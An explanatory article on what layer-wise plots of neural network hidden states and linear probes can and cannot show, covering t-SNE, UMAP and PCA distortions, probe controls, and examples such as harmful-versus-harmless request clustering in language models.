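# Does a Cluster in a Network's Hidden States Show That the Network Uses It? What Layer-Wise Plots Can and Cannot Establish

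## What does a layer-wise plot of hidden states show, and what do people infer from it?

A layer-wise plot is a series of two-dimensional pictures of a neural network's internal state, one per layer. Each dot represents one input, and its colour shows the input's class. The colours are often mixed together in the first layers, but in later layers they tend to separate into clusters, which are groups of dots that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Researchers have made such plots for image classifiers and language models. Some of them infer that the network's answer is already determined at the layer where the clusters appear, and that the layers after it add little.

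### From input to answer

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that the network holds after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Most language models are transformers, and Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, describe the path of a text through one. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. A layer has two working parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds the output of both parts to the vector that came in:

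$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \Delta_{l+1}$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $l$, and $\Delta_{l+1}$ is whatever the next layer computes from it and, through attention, from the tokens before it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) writes the sum out from the start, which for a model with $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L.$$

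The native head is the network's own final step, applied after the last layer. In a language model, it rescales $h_L$ and converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. In an image classifier, it produces one score per class.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference between classes that one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. We should therefore expect by default to find the same cluster ten layers later, even if no layer in between uses it.

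Some recent models depart from this formula. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams, which learned matrices mix at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most methods for studying the inside of transformers assume a single stream. Anyone plotting such a model's hidden states has to choose which stream or mixture of streams to plot.

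### Making the plot

The researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through the trained network and records the hidden states. In a language model every token has its own hidden state, so the researcher must pick a token position. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. With $N$ questions, $L$ layers and $D$ numbers per hidden state, this gives an $N \times L \times D$ array, and the researcher can plot each layer's slice as one picture.

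$D$ is in the thousands (4,096 in LLaMa-7B), so plotting the hidden states requires reducing them to two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most and uses the first two as axes. t-SNE arranges the dots so that inputs with similar hidden states are close together, and gives much less weight to large distances. UMAP links each hidden state to its near neighbours in a graph, then draws the graph in two dimensions. None of these methods uses the class labels, so colours that separate reflect something in the hidden states, although each method can distort how the points are arranged.

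The choice of colours determines what the plot can show. A researcher can colour each dot by the correct answer or by the answer the network went on to give. Coskun and colleagues used the correct answer. The two colourings differ only where the network made a mistake, so only those dots let a reader see whether a hidden state lies with the true class or with the class the network chose.

### Two older examples

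Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted successive layers of two image classifiers. One was a 177-layer network that sorts small greyscale images of clothing into ten classes. They used test images, reduced each layer's output to 50 dimensions with PCA, and then ran t-SNE from the same random seed each time to make the layers easier to compare. In the clothing network, different classes separated at different depths. Trousers were already separate at layer 17, the earliest they plotted. Sandals separated from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts separated from one another only at layer 173.

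Up to layer 49, bags formed two distant clusters, one of bags with a raised handle or strap and one of bags without. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and had merged in the last pictures. Training rewarded the network only for the label "bag", not for telling the two kinds apart.

Hoyt and Owen's other network sorts colour photographs of animals and vehicles. In the t-SNE pictures, cats and dogs stayed connected up to layer 56, the last one before the output layer (layer 60). When Hoyt and Owen trained a new classifier on the output of each layer, its test accuracy over all ten classes had nearly stopped rising by layer 30, even though the t-SNE picture of that layer still showed a lot of overlap.

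Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) give a well-known example for language models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in matched form ("How to construct a false narrative...", "How to construct a sturdy bridge..."), gave them to eight chat models, and applied PCA to the top-layer hidden state of the last input token. This produced one plot per model rather than a series across layers. A straight line largely separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

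The models' behaviour was much less uniform than that. Without a safety prompt (an added instruction to refuse harmful requests), llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful requests, while openchat-3.5 complied with 67% of them even though its hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests. Zheng and colleagues then recoloured the same dots by how often the model refused over 20 sampled replies, and fitted another line for refusal. Safety prompts changed the models' behaviour and moved the dots in the direction of more refusal, for harmless requests too, but did not make the harmful and harmless groups noticeably easier to tell apart.

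### Four claims

Recent layer-wise plots do not all show the same pattern. *CLUE* (2025) plotted changes in hidden states for a model's successful and failed answers. The two groups overlapped in shallow layers, separated in middle layers and were compact at the end. *StateSwap* (2026) plotted hidden states for two framings of a multiple-choice question, one supporting an option and the other eliminating one. These separated in the middle layers, then less clearly towards the end. The study used the plots modestly, combining them with numerical measures of separation to choose the layers for an experiment (layers 11 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B).

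Other papers draw stronger conclusions from their plots. Coskun and colleagues saw clusters emerge between layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3-8B and called such layers "decision-critical". *MedJev* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots hidden states at four depths of Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model that takes images and text as input. Correct and incorrect answer options had separated well before the final layer, and the separation sharpened little after that. The paper calls this "the reason why a model that keeps only 23 layers loses no accuracy".

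That sentence travels from a picture to a statement about which layers a network needs. There are four different claims along the way:

1. *Presence*: the hidden state at this layer contains information about the class.
2. *Readability*: a stated reader can recover the class from the hidden state.
3. *Use*: changing that information in the hidden state, and nothing else, changes the network's output.
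4. *Dispensability*: the network would give the same answers without the later layers.

It is unsurprising to find information in a layer's hidden states when the input already contained it. Hoyt and Owen repeat an observation by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio that a layer's output can contain less information than the previous layer's, but never more, because the layer has nothing else to compute from. For example, the pixels of a photograph of a cat already contain the information needed to identify the cat. In a transformer, this limit applies to all the tokens' hidden states taken together. A single token's hidden state can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

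A clear cluster is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about a property, if the cluster is in the hidden states and not only in the plot, but a missing cluster is poor evidence that the information is absent. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found that texts in different languages form separate clusters near the input and the output and mix in between, and took this to suggest that the middle layers abstract away from the language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) trained a probe (a small classifier) to identify the language from the hidden states of a different multilingual model. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11, but guessing would give 17%, so the hidden states still contained some information about the language.

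Information can be present in a hidden state without being readable, because readability depends on what is reading it. A probe, the native head, the network's next layer and a person looking at a scatter plot each read a hidden state differently, so information that one can extract may be unavailable to another. Coskun and colleagues measured readability in two ways. They measured class separation in the full space with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when classes overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant groups. They also decoded answers directly from the intermediate hidden states.

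| Model, on easy science questions | Layers compared | Silhouette score | Accuracy of decoded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 24 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 33% → 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 15 | −0.01 → 0.07 | 29% → 71% |

Both measures jump at the same layer, so the clusters in Qwen3-8B mark a real change. But a score of 0.07 indicates very weak clustering, and the answer was already readable for most questions.

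People sometimes use a plot as additional evidence that information can be read from the hidden states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) treats t-SNE clusters at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B as confirmation of what a probe had found there. However, the plot and the probe draw on the same vectors, and their agreement doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

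Information can be readable from a network's hidden states without the network using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note the same gap in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes a similar gap inside a language model. Harmful and harmless requests differed most at layer 9, though not by much. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was far larger at layer 18 than at layer 4, and its direction was almost unrelated to the harmfulness difference. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction at layer 10, its effect on the scores for refusal words disappeared before the output.

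Evidence that a network uses a cluster requires an intervention, and the results still need careful interpretation. Coskun and colleagues removed the ten strongest principal components from the hidden states at the layer where the clusters appear. The clusters broke up and accuracy fell by as much as 40%. This points towards use, but the ten directions may carry more than the answer, so the test does not fully isolate the answer's effect. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy dropped only slightly because the clusters formed again in later layers.

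Even if the network uses the information in the hidden state at layer 15, it may still need the later layers. That information can reach the native head directly, by staying in the sum, or indirectly, when later layers read it and write something new. In the indirect case, the network uses the information only through the layers that look idle in the plot. The recovery in Qwen3-8B suggests that its later layers can do much more than pass along a finished answer.

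In *MedJev*, Zhang and colleagues deleted layers 24 to 31 and measured an average accuracy of 69.06% on four medical benchmarks, against 68.93% with all 32 layers. Before testing, they gave both versions a new head and trained them on 174,360 medical examples, adjusting the remaining language layers as well. The result is useful for anyone who wants a fast medical classifier, because it shows that the remaining layers are enough after retraining. It doesn't establish whether the network could do without the deleted layers if its weights were left unchanged.

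### One token position, one moment

An image classifier gives its answer in one pass, so a plot of its layers covers the whole computation. A language model has a hidden state at every token, and the choice of token can change which property the clusters reflect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. In the same models and for the same requests, they found clusters by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's behaviour at the second. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay with other harmful requests at the end of the request, but with other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. According to a forum post with the same title, the end of the request was the only one of the adjacent positions they checked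 that showed clustering by harmfulness.

A decision can also form as the model generates tokens. Zheng and colleagues could not detect refusals to harmful requests by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", partly because some replies opened with a refusal and then complied. A plot of hidden states at the last prompt token would not directly show that change.

The interval is longer with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. The answer changed at some point in 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. How early the answer settles seems to depend heavily on the task. On school arithmetic problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models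 which eventually got the answer right already had it after the first written step in fewer than 5% of cases. When the task was to choose between tools, Datta and colleagues saw almost no changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes tell from the hidden states, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they pushed the hidden states along the direction they had found, between 7% and 79% of the decisions reversed, depending on the model and the benchmark. A layer-wise plot at the last prompt token could plausibly capture much of such a decision. For the arithmetic problems, most of the computation that produces the answer has not yet happened at that token, at any layer.

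## Can the picture itself mislead about what is in the hidden states?

A plot can show tight, distant clusters even when the groups are barely apart in the full space, or a shapeless cloud even when the groups are distinct. A cluster can also be real but reflect a different property from the one the colours represent.

A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between high-dimensional points. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) consider points scattered at random over a very high-dimensional sphere. Whatever method draws the plot, almost every point ends up very close to another that was clearly separate from it on the sphere. Methods differ in which distances they fail to preserve.

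### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE starts from $n$ hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and looks for $n$ positions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in the plane. It first turns the distances from each hidden state to all the others into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $x_i$ with width $\sigma_i$. Close neighbours get high probabilities, and the probabilities for each $i$ add up to 1.

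The user sets the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. A common default is 30. The program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of that point's probabilities equals the logarithm of the perplexity. Points in a crowded region get a narrow bell curve and isolated points get a wide one, so the plot loses most of the information about how dense each cluster was. The program then averages the two probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of points, $n$, which gives $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

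For the dots in the plane, t-SNE uses a different curve, Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. The numerator drops to 1% of its maximum when two dots are about 10 units apart, compared with 3 units under a Gaussian of width 1. Pairs that were only moderately far apart can therefore end up very far apart in the plot, with white space between them.

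Finally, the program moves the dots to bring the $q_{ij}$ as close as possible to the $p_{ij}$. It does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two dots attract each other when $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other when it is smaller. Most programs strengthen the attraction during the first steps, which pulls the dots into tight clumps. The search ends at an arrangement that no small move improves, and different starting arrangements can lead to different final ones.

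### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Earlier theoretical work showed that round, widely separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in a t-SNE plot. A reader of a plot faces the reverse question of how strong the clusters in the data are when the plot shows clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) asked this question in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

They measured strength with the silhouette score. For a point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

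$$s(i) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the score of the whole dataset is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Bergam and colleagues proved that the plot does not determine this score. For any clustered dataset, one can construct another with any chosen fraction of its score, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both at every perplexity. The clusters in a plot can even have a perfect score of 1 while the data behind it has a score arbitrarily close to 0.

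The reason lies in the first formula. Suppose that any two hidden states in the same group have a squared distance of 1, and any two in different groups a squared distance of 4. The distances are then 1 and 2, and the silhouette score is 0.5. Now add 100 to every squared distance, giving 101 and 104. The distances become 10.05 and 10.20, their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.015, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015. But the added constant $C$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

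$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

With two groups of two points and $\sigma_i = 1$, the probabilities for each point are 0.69 for its partner and 0.15 for each point in the other group, both before and after the change. The change doesn't affect the probabilities at any other width either, so the perplexity setting selects the same widths. The later steps use only these probabilities, so the plots are the same.

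Such a constant can easily arise in practice. If each point moves a distance of $\sqrt{50}$ along its own direction, at right angles to everything else, every squared distance grows by 50 + 50 = 100. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly this effect, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring it can be an advantage. The noise also wouldn't affect a probe that reads only the direction in which the groups differ. The t-SNE plot is therefore a fair sign that neighbours tend to share a class, but not that the groups are far apart relative to their own spread. Such noise may also be why the answers in Llama-3.2-3B were mostly readable at a layer where the silhouette score was only 0.07.

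Bergam and colleagues also tested this on real data from 2,638 single cells. They built an "impostor" dataset with the same ranking of distances but far weaker clusters, and the two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable. Researchers often apply PCA before t-SNE, as Hoyt and Owen did. This makes the cancellation inexact, but strong and weak clusters still produced similar plots. UMAP also produced similar plots for the cells and the impostor, although the clusters were in different places.

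When all points are nearly the same distance apart, t-SNE can produce almost any plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by around 1%, and obtained very different plots. They designed those changes to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident. In another experiment, they sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the two groups. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most points, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though the PCA plot barely changed. Adding the average hidden state to the data before running t-SNE, perhaps to mark the centre, risks the same result.

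UMAP can exaggerate gaps too. *EmbedOR* (2025) compares several methods on images of handwritten digits, where 1s can look like 4s or 7s. UMAP placed the 1s far from both.

### Clusters and outliers that t-SNE hides

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found five datasets where this happened, including sensor readings from a space shuttle, radar profiles of forests and simulated particle collisions. For each dataset, they built a table of which points were neighbours and sorted it by cluster. Most neighbours fell within the same cluster, so the clusters were visible in the same information that t-SNE receives. The t-SNE plots instead showed a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a tangle.

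Varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 on the three smallest datasets did not bring out the main clusters, and neither did two other ways of minimising the KL divergence, even when the divergence fell. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show the clusters, although its plots had a higher KL divergence than the t-SNE plots. So the problem was t-SNE's objective rather than poor optimisation. None of these datasets consists of hidden states, so the results establish only that a shapeless t-SNE plot is weak evidence against clusters.

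Li and Mossel prove a related result. If all the original points are equally far apart, the arrangement with the lowest possible KL divergence has every dot in the same place. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, it has nearly all the dots in a tiny region. Real programs usually stop at some other arrangement, so the result is more a warning about the quantity t-SNE minimizes than a prediction of what a plot will look like.

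A t-SNE plot can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues sampled 5,050 users from a financial dataset, 50 of whom were committing fraud. The fraudulent users were outliers, and PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. In a layer-wise plot, an outlier might be an input that the network handles unusually, and t-SNE could place it inside an ordinary cluster.

### How researchers choose their plots

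*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), however, rates t-SNE and UMAP as better than PCA for finding outliers, mainly because participants in an earlier user study did best with those two methods. The proof by Bergam and colleagues is about how extreme an outlier looks, which is somewhat different from whether people can spot it. I would still expect PCA to be safer for an input that is very far from all the others.

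Jeon and colleagues are mainly concerned with judging how far apart colour-coded classes are. People often do this to explain how a trained model tells its classes apart, and readers of layer-wise plots do the same. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP can show whether classes mix, but exaggerate the distance between them. PCA is more suitable for judging distance.

In a review of 136 papers on visual data analysis that used dimensionality reduction, t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31. Both were common even in tasks they do not suit. In 44% of cases the paper gave no reason for its choice of method, and almost none reported the settings or the random seed.

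Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 practitioners. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easier to interpret or better looking, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything else. The sample is small, and the reviewed papers come from visualization research, not from the study of neural networks. But hand-tuning would be especially misleading in a layer-wise plot, because if a researcher adjusts the settings until the classes separate, the layer at which they first separate depends partly on how much adjusting the researcher did.

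### What PCA leaves out

PCA is easier to reason about because it projects the hidden states onto a plane, and this projection never increases the distance between two points. Two clusters that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full space. But the plot omits the spread in all other directions, so the gap between the clusters may still be small compared with their spread in the full space.

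The more serious problem is that PCA selects directions by variance, and a network can depend on a direction with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network got both right on new inputs. In the hidden states just before its final step, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible pattern for the hard one.

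Someone who coloured that plot by the hard feature would conclude that the network had not yet computed it, even though the network gives the correct answer one step later. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, also found similar biases towards features that were more common in the data. The gap between easy and hard features arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it.

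A few unusually long vectors can also dominate a PCA plot. Ning and colleagues found that the hidden states at the first token position in GPT-2 and LLaMa are far longer than the others, which can obscure the structure among the rest. Scaling all vectors to the same length reduces the problem but discards any information in their lengths.

A series of plots can also mislead because researchers often fit PCA separately at each layer. The horizontal axis may then stand for topic at one layer and class at the next. Suppose the variance along the direction that separates the classes grows over four layers from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, while the second-strongest of the other directions stays at 4.5. The class direction enters the top two, and therefore the plot, only at the third layer. The clusters seem to appear suddenly there, even though the variance grew steadily. The jump that Coskun and colleagues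 found in Qwen3-8B is not an illusion of this kind, since they also measured it in the full space.

Plots can also change when the network has hardly changed. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) follows a digit classifier that began to stabilise after about 30 passes through the training data, but its t-SNE and UMAP plots still looked quite different from one pass to the next. The article also describes a layer that only reverses the sign of every number. Each dot moves to the opposite side of the plot, although the distances between hidden states stay the same.

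### A real cluster with the wrong label

Even strong clusters that are present in the full space may follow a property that only correlates with the label. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* contains an example. For each layer, the study divided the distance between the centres of the true and hallucinated answers by the average spread within each group. In several cases this ratio was highest at the very first layers, although the point clouds there overlapped heavily. At those layers, the ratio reflected which words the texts contained and had little to do with truth.

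In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the separation between harmful and harmless requests that several earlier studies had plotted. They had a language model replace the harmful content in harmful requests with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length. If the clusters reflected harmfulness, these cleaned requests should have moved towards the harmless ones. In PCA plots for three models, the cleaned requests stayed with the harmful originals.

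Classifiers trained on the hidden states made the same mistake. Those for Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.5% of the original requests in one dataset as harmful, but only 20.6% of the cleaned versions as harmless. When Wang and colleagues also rephrased the cleaned requests, the latter figure rose to 96%. The classifiers were evidently responding to how the requests were phrased. They also responded to individual words, misclassifying as harmful 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple method that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the hidden states, usually reached over 95% accuracy on the original task.

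The models may still be able to recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. That test used the original datasets, though, so the phrasing could have helped the models too. The hidden states may also have held information about harmfulness in directions that the PCA plots did not show and the classifiers did not use. Phrasing was enough to tell the training datasets apart, so training would have done little to make the classifiers use that information.

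Zheng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing their harmful and harmless requests in matched form. Sentence structure is therefore unlikely to explain the clusters in their plots, but particular words still could.

### Checks

The most direct way to check a plot is to compute silhouette scores from the original hidden states at every layer. Scores computed from the points in a t-SNE plot cannot replace these, as the proof by Bergam and colleagues shows. Low scores in the full space can also mislead. A feature that accounts for 5% of the variance, like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' network, would score only about 0.05 even if the network always computed it correctly. A probe can find such a feature, but probes need their own controls.

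Running t-SNE or UMAP with several random seeds and settings shows which clusters are accidents of a single run. Every layer should get the same settings, chosen before anyone looks at the colours. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a cluster is strong, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged at every perplexity.

To compare layers, a researcher can fit PCA once and use the same axes throughout, as Ning and colleagues' software allows. This makes sense in a transformer, where all layers add to the same residual stream. If a network's layers differ in size, their hidden states must be aligned first. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) presents a method for this. It also helps to look beyond the first two components, and Ning and colleagues plot all 15 pairs of the first six. Hoyt and Owen instead chose projections that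 bring out particular classes. Axes chosen using labels need testing on new inputs, because with 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate even randomly assigned labels.

Matched inputs address the labelling problem. The researcher varies the property of interest while keeping the wording, length and format as similar as possible, then keeps the property fixed and changes the wording. If the clusters follow the wording, the label on the plot is wrong.

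An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights provides a baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a striking diamond-shaped lattice that appears when one plots every number in a hidden state across the layers. The same lattice appeared in networks with random weights, so training had not created it, although training did change its shape. *A Masked Autoencoder Approach to Unsupervised Steel Surface Defect Recognition* (2026) applies this check to clusters of images of damaged steel, using the same UMAP and clustering procedure each time:

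| Input to UMAP | Silhouette score | Accuracy of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.432 | 34.7% |
| Untrained network | 0.392 | 40.8% |
| Trained network | 0.726 | 91.3% |

Training clearly made a difference here. But the procedure produced a silhouette score of around 0.4 even when its clusters matched the types of damage poorly, so a score of that size from a trained network would have meant little by itself. If harmful and harmless requests already form separate clusters in a language model with random weights, those clusters must come from the text of the requests and not from anything the model has learned.

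### What a plot is good for

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, defend these plots as a way of exploring data. A plot can suggest a hypothesis, which the researcher should then test by other means. It can also expose wrong labels, duplicated samples and errors in processing, and it lets readers examine data that few of them would ever download. The reviewers' own plots had turned up things they were not looking for, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts.

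Layer-wise plots can do the same for neural networks. Hoyt and Owen's plots showed two clusters of bags, which an accuracy score for the ten clothing classes would not have revealed because the labels didn't describe handles.

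## If a probe can read the answer at a layer, does the network use it?

The network does not necessarily use an answer that a probe can read. If a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the label in a form that a small classifier can read. The network's later layers may use all, some or none of that information.

### How a linear probe works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which researchers have applied to a wide range of language models. The network stays frozen throughout. The researcher runs labelled inputs through it and records each input's hidden state $h$ at one layer. For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a linear probe then computes

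$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability it gives to class 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct class:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{p}_i) \,\big]$$

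The researcher then applies the probe to the hidden states of new inputs and counts how often it is right. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), found that the classes became easier to separate with each layer, although the network had been trained to separate them only at the last one.

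A probe is better evidence than a plot. It uses all 4,096 dimensions instead of two, and it is trained to find the direction that best predicts the label, so it can find low-variance features that PCA leaves out. The result is also a number that other people can check.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Take 200 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. A probe fits these labels perfectly if it satisfies

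$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 200.$$

These are 200 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 numbers in $w$, plus $b$). They have a solution for any set of labels unless some of their left-hand sides are linear combinations of others, which is unlikely for 200 different inputs. The probe then reaches 100% accuracy even when the labels are coin tosses. On new inputs with new coin tosses, it would be right half the time.

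In a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate 200 randomly labelled inputs perfectly. Scatter plots make this hard to anticipate, because a straight line will almost never separate 200 randomly labelled dots in a plane. Only the probe's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on therefore counts as evidence that the answer can be read at that layer. If the researcher also picks the best of many layers, that choice needs a third set of inputs, separate from those used for training and final testing.

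### Random labels and simple probes

Testing a probe on held-out data prevents only some kinds of memorising. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. Words such as "dog" will appear in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word will do well even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

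Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one its selectivity. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

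| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large perceptron could learn nearly any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo had computed. This is the main argument for simple probes, since a flexible probe with enough data could recognise cats even from raw pixels.

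Memorising can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer. A small change in a probe's accuracy between layers may therefore have little to do with the property it is meant to detect.

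*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this one. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag, which makes the task unlike natural language. Selectivity is probably best treated as a warning about the probe's capacity, not as a measure of how much grammar the network has learned.

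A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they used information besides position.

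### A readable answer that the network ignores

A probe can pass all of these controls and still read something the network never uses. Suppose that an input's class $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often, and that the hidden state consists of two numbers:

$$a = 3y + \varepsilon_a, \qquad b = y + \varepsilon_b$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The native head uses only $b$ and outputs +1 if $b$ is positive and −1 if $b$ is negative.

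A probe that reads the sign of $a$ is wrong only when the noise in $a$ exceeds 3 in the wrong direction, so it is right 99.9% of the time. The network is wrong whenever the noise in $b$ exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so it is right 84.1% of the time. If we set $a$ to zero for every input, the probe can only guess, but the network's answers stay the same.

Held-out data, shuffled labels or a simpler probe would not reveal the problem, because those controls test the probe, not what the native head reads. A plot would be just as misleading. The first principal component runs mostly along $a$ and carries 92% of the variance. Along it, the two classes form clusters with centres 6.3 standard deviations apart.

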